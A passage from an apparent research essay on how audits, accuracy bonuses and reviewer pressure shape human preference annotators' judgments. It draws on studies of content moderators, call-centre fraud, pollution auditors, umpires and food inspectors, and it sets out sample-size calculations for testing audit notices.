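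The model also assumes that annotators can adjust their effort in tiny steps. If they could choose from only a few levels, the company's loss from not seeing effort would shrink exponentially as checks increased, as Frick and colleagues had shown. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a short list of effort levels unnatural for annotation. That seems right for how closely someone reads, but some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to run the code or look up a claim. The slow rate may therefore be too pessimistic for work that consists mainly of such choices.

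Most importantly for preference data, annotators in the model can change only θ. They can't pass a check by learning what the reviewer likes, so the model's results are about effort and don't show how a bonus affects criterion shift.

### Paying for each correct answer

A company could pay annotators for each gold question they get right instead of offering a single bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that under this linear pay, the company's loss compared with observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n. No other kind of contract makes the loss shrink faster. With many small payments, an annotator's total pay depends less on luck than it does with one large payment.

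In the 20-question example, though, linear pay would require the company to pay 95 cents per correct answer to make an improvement from 70% to 90% worth $3.80. A 90% annotator's pay would vary less, with a standard deviation of $1.27 compared with $1.70 under the pass-or-fail bonus. But that annotator would collect $17.10 on average, and someone who guessed would collect $9.50, compared with almost nothing under the pass-or-fail bonus. The company would have to cut base pay to afford this, which annotators might refuse and minimum-wage rules might forbid.

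### How many checks it takes to judge one annotator

Even without a bonus, a company needs enough checks to tell careful annotators from careless ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues used four datasets to estimate how many checks this takes when experts review ordinary preference pairs. On three of the datasets, it took 100 to 500 checks per annotator to bring the combined rate of both errors (passing a careless annotator and failing a careful one) down to a reasonable level, even in the best case, where the reviewer knew what share of people would prefer each answer. Far fewer checks were enough on the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, having experts review several hundred of them would be so expensive that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

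Close pairs are the reason. Suppose that a company wants to tell θ = 0.9 from θ = 0.5, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If 70% of careful annotators and 70% of experts would choose the same answer on every pair, the two annotators' agreement scores are almost identical:

| Kind of check | Expected score at θ = 0.9 | Expected score at θ = 0.5 | Checks needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
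| Expert review of close pairs | 57% | 54% | 2,600 |
| Same pair shown twice | 91% | 73% | 45 |
| Gold questions with a clear answer | 95% | 75% | 30 |

The middle row uses the formula for repeated pairs from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who recommend these pairs for subjective work. Annotators repeat their choice with probability ½ + θ(1 − δ)/2. Here δ is how often even a committed annotator has no stable preference and picks at random, and it is set to 0.1.

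Their comparison is too favourable to repeated pairs because it assumes that careless annotators repeat their choice only half the time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat it every time, and an annotator who knows about the repeats and is paid for consistency has a reason to adopt such a rule. Repeated pairs therefore work best alongside gold questions in which the longer answer is often wrong.

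### When annotators can recognise the gold questions

Everything so far assumes that annotators take the same care over checked and unchecked items. Suppose the 20 gold questions are part of a batch of 200 and an annotator can recognise all 20. The annotator can answer those with 97.5% accuracy, pass 99.9% of the time, and guess on the other 180. If working carefully on the whole batch costs $3.80, working carefully on only the gold questions costs about 38 cents. A larger bonus won't help, because it gives the annotator no reason to be careful with the 180 unchecked items.

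The incentive also weakens if annotators recognise some of the gold questions. An annotator who spots ten of the twenty and gets them all right needs only seven correct answers from the other ten to pass. Improving from 70% to 90% accuracy on the unrecognised items is then worth $1.69 instead of $3.80, and someone who guesses on them still passes 17% of the time. Not everyone would take advantage of this, since the workers Checco and colleagues studied did not neglect the items that were probably unchecked.

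Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using an existing reward model to choose gold questions from the ordinary data. The model estimates the probability that people prefer each answer in a pair, and the company takes the pairs with the most certain predictions. On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the predictions matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, and suggest that human experts could screen the candidates.

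Gold questions look like the others but are easier. An annotator who skims may get the obvious pairs right and do badly on closer ones, so their score on the gold questions would overstate how carefully they judged the rest.

Their Prolific experiment compared such realistic gold questions with instructed ones, which included a line telling the annotator which response to select. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 if they answered both gold questions correctly. The researchers measured accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs by comparing each choice with the one already recorded in the dataset.

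| Kind of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the larger gap means realistic questions influence annotators' behavior more. But the gap could just as well be larger because realistic questions are better at separating careful annotators from careless ones. Suppose half the annotators in each group are careful, with 95% accuracy, and half are careless, with 80%. If a check classifies 90% of both kinds correctly, those who pass average 93.5% accuracy and those who fail average 81.5%, a gap of 12 points. If it classifies only 75% correctly, the gap is 7.5 points. These gaps are close to the ones in the experiment, even though no annotator in this example changes how they work and average accuracy is 87.5%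 under both checks.

Testing for a change in behaviour means comparing the average accuracy of all 45 people who had realistic questions with that of all 45 who had instructed ones. The result depends on how many people passed in each group. If slightly over half passed in each, and the rate was the same in both, the published figures imply no difference in overall accuracy.

The instructed questions may also have sorted people badly because, in this experiment, they could conflict with the task. Annotators were asked to select the safer response, but the researchers added a line instructing them to select a response chosen at random. When that was the less safe response, a conscientious annotator who kept to the original task would fail. The experiment is reasonable evidence that realistic questions identify good annotators better than these instructed questions did, but it provides no evidence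 that realistic questions make anyone more careful.

### When annotators use AI

The model assumes that annotators either judge a pair themselves or answer at random, but many can now use a language model instead. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that crowdworkers' growing use of language models could compromise datasets meant to record human input.

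An accuracy bonus gives annotators less reason to check an AI's answer when the AI is rarely wrong. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who can either accept an AI's answer or check it. If the AI is wrong with probability p, careful checking improves the annotator's accuracy by at most p. With a $1 reward for a correct answer, checking therefore raises expected pay by at most 20 cents when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and by at most one cent when it is wrong 1% of the time. They prove that under linear pay, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated payment rules can slow this growth, but under any rule that rewards only observed accuracy, including rules based on ordinary gold questions, the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

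One proposed solution is to make the AI's answer wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks, ρ, and pay a bonus b to annotators who correct it. In the simplest example, where annotators value money at face value, the chance that an annotator catches an error is ρ × b, however accurate the AI normally is. Halving the share of planted errors therefore requires doubling the bonus to keep that chance the same. Annotators can't easily game these checks, because they normally have to check the AI's answer to spot a planted error, which is the work the company wanted.

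Planting errors works if the company supplies the AI, but it can't plant them in a chatbot that annotators open on their own. If the company chooses gold questions by a reward model's certainty, a chatbot will probably get them right too, so an annotator who pastes every pair into one could pass the whole audit. A company worried about this should include pairs that its experts find clear but current models misjudge, and replace them as the models improve.

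Experiments with AI-assisted raters give little reason to expect an ordinary accuracy bonus to help much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating AI output could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. The bonus did not improve overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. Among raters whose assistant supplied search results and evidence, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Luck may have weakened the incentive, since a rater with 70% accuracy who completed only six ratings would have earned the bonus 42% of the time. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected an AI's labels, and extra pay for the top performers likewise made no meaningful difference. Neither result confirms the theory of Yin and her co-workers, because extra effort may not have helped on these tasks.

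### How workers respond to the audit rate they perceive

A bonus can work as the models predict only if people notice how closely the company checks them and act on it. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested this at a telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back a sample of donors, docked employees' pay for false pledges, and told them the results each week.

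At four centres, the company secretly called back 25% of donors but reported only part of what it found. From the results they saw, employees would have inferred an audit rate of 10%, 5%, 2% or zero. Neither they nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The table shows the number of suspicious pledges, such as those where the donor denied having pledged, among employees who had answered a survey just before the experiment began.

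| Audit rate employees could observe | Employees | Suspicious pledges, first week | Suspicious pledges, second week | Employees with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

Employees first saw the new results at the end of the first week. Suspicious pledges then rose most at the centre where no false pledges were reported, while the other three showed no clear pattern. That centre already had the most suspicious pledges, so its staff may have differed from the start. But the company later changed the rates at three of the centres, and when Nagin and colleagues compared the same people over time, they still found that each unreported suspicious pledge led to about 0.7 more the following week.

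Employees could have worked out quickly that checks had stopped. The researchers estimated that someone who invented four pledges a week under a 10% audit rate would have a clean report about a quarter of the time. Three such employees would all have clean reports in the same week only 1.6% of the time. Annotators who share a chat group can compare audit results in the same way.

Even at the centre with no reported false pledges, 23 of the 39 employees did not increase their suspicious pledges. Employees with a poor opinion of the company responded almost twice as strongly to getting away with a false pledge as those with a good opinion. Employees who thought it would be hard to find a similar job also responded more strongly, although they had more to lose. So the principal-agent model describes some workers fairly well and others badly, and how a company treats its annotators may matter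 as much as its audit rate.

Skimming an answer is also easier to excuse than inventing a pledge, which is deliberate fraud, so preference annotators might respond to a lower audit rate more readily than these employees did. Stronger penalties would not clearly fix this. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment that hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made them less punctual whatever the penalty.

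The call-centre experiment also shows that a company can choose separately how many items to check and how many results to report. It may need hundreds of checks to measure an annotator's accuracy, but those checks give the annotator no reason to be careful if he or she never learns of them. Reporting a small, steady sample of results would remind annotators that they are audited, and the company could use the remaining checks to find out how they work when they don't expect to be checked.

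## Deciding how much an annotator's score should count for pay and employment

Annotators with low scores can lose their jobs as well as a bonus of a few dollars. Nobody appears to have tested how the threat of losing the job changes preference annotators' judgments. The closest evidence comes from other audited work. Content moderators and AI raters have described the pressure they are under, and researchers have measured how checks affected pollution auditors, baseball umpires and food inspectors.

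### A 95% target and sixty checks a week

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. Their account is several years old, but it describes how moderators were scored in unusual detail.

A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of those decisions for audit. Another Cognizant employee, known as a QA (for quality assurance), judged those posts again, and Facebook's own staff reviewed some of the QA's verdicts. Facebook called the result "accuracy" and set a target of 95%. Moderators who scored below it risked losing their jobs. Moderators lost points even when they were right to remove a post but gave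 the wrong reason.

Facebook's "accuracy" score measured how often moderators and auditors agreed. Miguel, a moderator, pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct.

Sixty checks are also too few to hold someone to a 95% target every week. The table shows how often moderators would miss the target by chance, assuming every decision is equally likely to match the auditor's.

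| Moderator's long-run agreement with auditors | Below 95% on one week's 60 checks | Below 95% on four weeks' 240 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 61% | 86% |
| 95% | 35% | 42% |
| 97% | 11% | 3% |

If scored weekly, a moderator at 97% would miss the target five or six times a year, and one at 93% would meet it in four weeks out of ten. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial programme before firing anyone, but three former moderators told Newton that these were often a pretext for pushing people out.

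Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose that moderators make the right call on 97% of posts and auditors on 95%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree 92.3% of the time, and the auditor will be wrong in 63% of their disagreements. The Phoenix site's actual score was about 92% when Newton wrote, and the site had never held the target for long. The moderators could have been more accurate than their auditors, though the score doesn't prove that they were.

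Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reports that Cognizant's Tampa site regularly missed its 98% target. With 60 checks, that target allows only one disagreement. A moderator who never made a mistake, checked by an auditor who is right 95% of the time, would reach it in only about one week in five.

Moderators could appeal, which they called "getting the point back". Someone with five errors in 60 checks has a score of 91.7%, and two successful appeals would raise it to 95%. Appeals can correct auditors' mistakes, but they also give moderators a reason to pressure auditors. Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors, yet two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling, and he began carrying a gun.

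An auditor who gives in to such pressure raises the agreement score without any change in the moderator's work. High stakes can therefore cause a criterion shift in the auditor as well as in the moderator, and a company that looks only at agreement will see an improvement in either case.

### How moderators and AI raters describe the pressure

Josh Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The New Republic about deciding hard cases, such as slurs whose meaning depends on context. While deciding, Sklar was already thinking about how to justify the decision if an auditor marked it wrong. In weekly audits, moderators had to cite the policy and explain how they had applied it.

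This could reflect extra effort, since a moderator who expects the question has a reason to reread the policy. Expecting the question could also push moderators toward whichever decision is easiest to defend. A preference annotator in the same position might choose a dull answer over a better one that contains a small factual slip, because the slip is easier to point to in a review than the quality of the writing.

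Newton's interviews suggest that moderators also struggled to find out what the standard was. During breaking news, managers posted conflicting instructions to an internal feed, which displayed them out of order. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because they followed an outdated post. Moderators tried to reach a consensus among themselves, and sometimes settled on the wrong one. Cognizant's managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook. When the rules did not explicitly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader made up a rule that moderators should allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A moderator could therefore protect their score by following the local rule, whether or not Facebook would have endorsed it.

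Removing quotas does not necessarily relieve the pressure. Facebook told its contractors not to press moderators to meet quotas, but moderators quoted in HeraldNet's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* said constant measurement of their accuracy felt just as bad.

People who rate AI answers describe some of the same problems. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025). Varsha Bansal interviewed raters at one of these contractors, GlobalLogic, for The Guardian in September 2025 (reprinted in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). One rater, Rachael Sawyer, described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each.

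Ten minutes may be enough for a short summary. But a rater comparing two 500-word answers needs more than four minutes to read them once at 240 words a minute, which leaves less than six to look up claims, choose an answer and write an explanation. If the company also scores the rater on agreement, the rater has a reason to predict the usual verdict, which is faster than checking the facts.

When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they could be required to meet and agree on a rating. One rater told Bansal that in practice the more forceful rater pressed the other to give way. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, warned in the article that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the outcome.

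Meetings like these can make an agreement score useless. Suppose two raters each identify the better of two answers 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 68% of pairs before meeting and on 100% afterwards. If the more forceful rater always wins, and forceful people are no more likely to be right, the final ratings are still only 80% accurate. If the rater who is right wins three out of four disagreements, accuracy rises to 88%. The company can't tell from the final ratings which case it is in, so it should also keep the ratings each person gave before the meeting.

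Some raters do not know what could get them dismissed. Contractors who trained AI through Uber, three of them on Google projects, complained of too little training and opaque dismissals, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber Google AI training contractors tell of long hours chaotic scheduling*. If a company removes people without explanation, the rest have to guess which judgments were unwelcome, and they may become cautious about far more than the company intended.

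These accounts are good evidence about incentives but weak evidence about how judgments changed. People who agree to talk to a journalist may be unusually unhappy, and a Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. The five volunteers Newton met at the Phoenix site said they felt safe and supported, but their boss was sitting beside them. More importantly, none of these reports compares the decisions of people who faced dismissal with those of similar people who did not. Even a moderator who sincerely says that audits made him more careful can't know what he would have decided without them.

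### Checking judgments against a measurement

The strongest evidence that audits can make judgments more accurate comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting factories there must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the regulator. Because the factory chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports high emissions may lose a customer.

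Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it. The researchers chose these factories' auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited without notice to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat.

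In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the engineers also took readings at some factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter, but only 41% were according to the engineers' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures.

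Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a share of legal readings about 29 percentage points higher than the engineers found. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Factories also reduced their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more honest reports.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors joining the new system can't be the whole explanation. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories in the new system than at other factories. When Duflo and colleagues instead compared each reported concentration with the engineers' reading, the difference within firms was less certain (p = 0.12). Still, the results suggest that auditors can be truthful where they expect a check and continue to misreport where they don't.

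The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. Auditors no longer had to please the factory to keep its business, which alone might have made many of them more honest. Higher pay by itself is a less likely explanation. Proper measurement cost an audit firm an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the readings, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A firm interested only in immediate profit would have taken the larger fee and kept inventing readings.

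Paying auditors for accuracy may have had a separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at factories in the new system, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. All these auditors switched to the new payments at once, so another change at that time could have contributed to the jump.

The payment formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the engineers', so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. Auditors therefore lost money mainly for consistently reading too high or too low. Annotation companies could likewise use items with a known correct choice to check whether an annotator consistently prefers longer answers, and give less weight to isolated mistakes.

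Baseball offers much more data, but a less certain result. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a "strike" if he judges that the pitch passed through the strike zone, and a "ball" if not. A strike helps the pitcher and a ball helps the batter. *Strike Three*, a 2011 paper by Christopher Parsons and three other economists, analysed 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008. During those years, about a third of ballparks had a camera system called QuesTec that recorded where each pitch went. According to SMU, the university where one of the economists worked, the league considered an umpire substandard if more than 10% of his calls disagreed with QuesTec's readings.

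Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* reports in a review of the research that umpires in parks without cameras were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the pitcher was of their own race. In parks with cameras, that difference was 1.07 points lower, which put pitchers of the umpire's own race at a disadvantage of 0.48 points. If the cameras had only removed the bias, the difference should have been close to zero. Umpires may have overcorrected, or the estimates may be off.

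The estimates are open to doubt. In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) studied the years 1997 to 2008 and found that the result depended on how they adjusted for differences between individuals. The cameras had no significant effect on racial bias when each pitcher had a single baseline, but an effect appeared when each pitcher had separate baselines for parks with and without cameras. Either choice is defensible, since pitchers may also behave differently in front of cameras.

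Some of the comparisons also rest on few pitches. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches thrown by Black pitchers. About 32% of such pitches were called strikes, and the standard error of that percentage is about 0.9 points, which is larger than the bias in question. Baseball Prospectus describes a study by Hamrick and Rasp of more than 13 million pitches, which found no significant sign that cameras changed racial bias.

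Later data cast doubt on whether cameras removed the bias. Every major-league park has had a pitch-tracking system since 2008. The thesis *Would “Robot Umpires” Reduce Discrimination?* examined more than three million pitches and found that umpires favoured players of their own race, with no decline between 2008 and 2020.

Umpires did become more accurate during part of that period. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. Calls at the edge of the zone became more consistent, and the area umpires treated as the strike zone moved closer to the rulebook's. But umpires favoured the home team's pitchers about as much in 2015 as in 2008. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that rewards for overall accuracy do not necessarily reduce bias. Every umpire worked under the cameras, so the study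 can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of training, feedback or younger umpires joining.

Suppose annotators' accuracy on gold questions rises from 85% to 95% because they catch more factual errors. They could still choose the longer answer whenever neither answer contains an error. The company would have good reason to reward the improvement, but it shouldn't assume that the annotators' other judgments have become less biased.

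### When a colleague or superior sets the standard

Food inspectors need judgment to apply their written code. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho (not the Ho who studied bonuses for proofreading) ran a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the inspection staff spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The group also met weekly to discuss the most confusing parts of the code.

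Pairs of inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. To find out whether the discussions changed everyday work, Ho analysed more than 28,000 inspections that staff from both groups carried out on their own. Those in the peer review group cited 17% to 19% more violations, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. In an article about the trial, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, attribute the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

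The increase in citations carried over to visits without a colleague, so inspectors can't only have been performing for whoever was beside them. But there was no independent record of what was wrong in each kitchen, so inspectors may have cited more because they noticed more or because they had adopted a stricter standard. In Wildman's experiment, trained pairs of observers also recorded more disruptive behaviour without agreeing any better.

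Inspectors in Seattle may have both found more real problems and changed their standards. One experienced inspector used to ask deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a machine that looks spotless can be dirty inside. Colleagues who copied this would find problems they had been missing. Inspectors also discussed how to assess risk and use their discretion, which could shift their standards without uncovering new problems. A researcher could distinguish these effects by sending a second team to the same kitchens with detailed instructions on what to look for, or by testing surfaces in a laboratory.

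The trial also provides little evidence about high-stakes review. Inspectors described learning from their peers, and one contrasted this with an earlier attempt at standardisation that had felt like "torture". The comparison group worked as before, without any review that threatened people's pay. So the trial supports peer review as a way to make decisions more consistent, but can't show whether it works better than discipline.

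Research on American veterans' benefits examines a review closer to an audit by a superior. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans whose claims the government has refused. For almost 15 years, the board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce how many cases a higher court sent back.

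In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the quality review programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals worked. Drafts were selected for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average. Review did not appreciably reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed or sent back. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between the programme's two aims, reducing errors and reporting high accuracy, since a reviewer who found more errors would have lowered the reported figure. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus, two members of the team, write that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful measure of the board's performance.

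The study measured what happened to a draft after someone had selected it. All the judges worked under the same programme, so they may all have written more carefully, and comparing their cases would not reveal that. The study is therefore better evidence that reviews can fail to correct errors than that expecting an audit fails to change how people work.

The board later compared its reviews with court outcomes. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that the board checks a random sample of drafts each month and tracks the outcomes of further appeals. But GAO found that the board had not fully assessed what caused its most common errors. An annotation company can make the same mistake if it counts disagreements every week without finding out whether they come from haste, unclear instructions or a reviewer's personal taste.

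### What a score can justify

In Gujarat, auditors could improve their match with the engineer's readings only by measuring more accurately, because the pollution in a chimney did not depend on what the engineer hoped to find. Annotators can match a preference reviewer's verdicts by learning what the reviewer likes, as in the yes-man model, so a company can't assume that an annotator who agrees with the reviewer is judging accurately.

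Showing that such work has improved requires evidence that the reviewer doesn't control. For the veterans' board, that evidence came from a higher court. For preference annotation, it could come from an error in an answer that later turned out to matter, or from the verdict of careful readers the annotators had never met. A court or an outside panel also expresses opinions, so its verdict is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it would at least show whether annotators had become better judges or had adapted to one reviewer. Without such evidence, a company can't use the rise in agreement that high stakes produce to justify those stakes.

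Verifiable mistakes, such as preferring code that does not run to code that does, are a better basis for pay. The company should still combine several weeks of results, because a score based on 60 checks varies too much by chance.

Before an error counts towards dismissal, a second reviewer should judge the item without seeing what the annotator or the first reviewer chose. In the earlier example, 63% of the marks against the moderator were the auditor's mistakes. Counting a mark only when both reviewers disagree with the moderator would cut that share to about 8%, if the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent. Only about five of every 60 checks would need a second review.

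When two reviewers share the same taste, their agreement can make the case against an annotator look stronger than it is. For example, two senior reviewers who dislike informal writing might independently reject the same friendly answer. Disagreements about style or tone should therefore lead to a conversation or a clearer instruction, and should not affect pay unless the written guidelines already cover them.

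When scores affect pay and jobs, reviewers also need protection from pressure to change them. At the Phoenix site, the QAs worked for the same contractor as the moderators, and that contractor had a target to meet. An annotation client could pay reviewers separately from the vendor whose work they check, assign them at random and keep their names from annotators. Annotators would still need a way to appeal, but their appeals would go in writing to someone other than the reviewer, so that nobody could get a point back by confronting the reviewer in person.

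## Testing for the effect in an annotation project

A company with several dozen annotators could run the missing experiment on its own project by varying what they read before they start work and scoring them on gold questions they can't recognise.

### Announcing a review for some blocks

The company divides each annotator's work into blocks of, for example, one week, and randomly chooses which blocks come with a daily notice such as "A reviewer will check your work this week". All blocks contain the same share of unmarked gold questions. The main result is the difference in accuracy on these questions between blocks with and without the notice.

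A reviewer has to check the announced blocks as promised, or annotators will learn to ignore the notice. Pay and feedback should be the same in blocks with and without the notice, because the observer studies confounded observation with feedback. Half the annotators should get one set of gold questions with the notice and another set without it, and the other half should get the reverse. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between the sets could look like an effect of the notice.

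Annotators who see the notice only in some weeks will probably assume that nobody checks their work in the other weeks. The test therefore compares work they think is checked with work they think is unchecked. This tells a company how much its announced checks overstate the quality of the rest of the work. To decide whether to announce checks at all, the company also needs a group that never sees a notice.

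### How many annotators the test needs

Suppose annotators get 75% of the gold questions right without the notice and 80% with it. If every careful reader would get these questions right, the commitment level rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The 5-point difference is close to the 4.6 points that Wildman found between overt and covert checks.

The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If all answers were independent, each condition would need

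$$(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.80\times 0.20+0.75\times 0.25}{(0.80-0.75)^2}\approx 1{,}090 \text{ answers}$$

Some annotators are more accurate than others, so answers from the same person resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of total variation that comes from differences between annotators. Even a value of 0.05 means here that annotators' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

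If half the annotators always see the notice and half never do, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of gold questions per annotator. With 50 questions each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each condition needs about 3,760 answers.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare treatments across hospitals. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain a solution in which each hospital unit uses one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. With annotators in place of hospital units and gold questions in place of patients, the factor becomes

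$$1+(m-1)\rho-m\eta$$

Here m is the number of gold questions an annotator answers in each condition, and η is the correlation between answers that the same annotator gives in different periods. The last term is the reduction from comparing each annotator with themselves. A good annotator is good in both periods, so this comparison removes most of the differences between people.

| Design | Answers per condition | Annotators, roughly |
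|---|---|---|
| Each annotator in one condition, 50 gold questions | 3,760 | 152 |
| Each annotator in both, 25 gold questions in each, η = 0.04 | 1,310 | 54 |
| The same, η = 0.025 | 1,720 | 70 |

The full formulas add about two annotators to each design.

The weak point of the calculation is η, which few studies report. In the intensive-care records that Arnup and colleagues analysed, η was 0.7 to 0.8 times ρ, and they mention a more cautious suggestion of half of ρ. In one of their examples, lowering η from 0.032 to 0.010 raised the number of intensive care units needed from 27 to 77.

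They also cite a review which found that 34% of sample-size calculations for such trials treated all observations as independent. If each annotator stays in one condition, that mistake would leave the company with less than a third of the answers it needs.

Detecting a smaller effect, such as a difference of 2.5 points, would take about 200 annotators even if each worked in both conditions. The workload is also larger than it appears from the table. If one pair in ten is a gold question, 25 gold questions require 250 pairs, or about 42 hours of work at ten minutes a pair.

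### Carry-over between blocks

The saving depends on annotators going back to their usual habits once the notice is gone. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) uses the term carry-over for an effect of one period's treatment that persists into the next.

If half of the five-point gain persists after the notice is removed, annotators who start with the notice score 80% and then 77.5%, while those who start without it score 75% and then 80%. The average is 80% with the notice and 76.25% without it, so the measured effect is 3.75 points instead of five, and the company would need about 92 annotators instead of 54 to detect it. Carry-over can also make the notice seem more effective than it is, if annotators relax after a week of being checked.

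Nothing can carry over into the first block, so the company can compare first blocks separately, but with 54 annotators this comparison has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real five-point difference. It is safer to prevent carryover by leaving a gap after each switch, for example by not counting the first two days. The lecture that alerted Reid and DeMaster's observers had lost its effect by the next day, but a study of four people is too small to show how long the gap should be.

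Annotators may also improve with practice, or the prompts may get harder. If half the annotators start with the notice and half start without it, these changes balance out across the group. With four blocks, the company could put the notice on the first and last blocks for half the annotators and on the middle two for the rest. Steady improvement would then cancel out within each person's results as well.

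A short test may overstate the effect of a permanent notice. *Measures of Facilitator Competent Adherence Used in Parenting Programs*, a review of ways to assess people who run parenting courses, gave studies credit for filming every session, because people get used to being recorded. Annotators may also stop reacting to a notice they see every morning. A company that plans to keep the notice should repeat the comparison a few months later.

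### Naming one of two reviewers

Gold questions with clear answers measure effort but are little help in measuring criterion shift. The company can measure it by adapting the design of *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, in which two assessors used different rules and the observers expected only one of the assessors.

In preference work, Reviewer A might favour the shorter of two correct answers and Reviewer B the one with more explanation. Before the test, both judge a set of pairs separately, and the company keeps the pairs on which they disagree. It gives all annotators the same short description of both reviewers' priorities and tells them to give their own preference. It then tells a random half that Reviewer A will check their work and the other half that Reviewer B will. Everyone has to read both descriptions, because annotators who saw only one might reasonably take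 it as an instruction.

The company only has to compare how often each group chooses reviewer A's answer because, as with the two assessors, extra care alone can't explain a shift towards whichever reviewer it names. If annotators who expect A to review their work choose A's answer 55% of the time, and those who expect B choose it 45% of the time, then naming the reviewer has changed what people choose.

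Each annotator should be given only one reviewer's name throughout the test, because people can't easily forget what a reviewer likes once they have worked to please that person. A change in effort is easier to reverse, since people can go back to skimming when an audit notice is removed.

This means the test needs more annotators, especially since annotators probably differ more in taste than in accuracy. If each annotator judges 20 disputed pairs and ρ = 0.2, detecting a split of 55% against 45% takes about 93 annotators per group. With η = 0.16, that number would fall to about 52 if everyone also judged 20 other disputed pairs before hearing about any reviewer and the analysis adjusted for those answers. Detecting a split of 60% against 40% would take about 23 per group without the adjustment.

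### Time, repeated pairs and position

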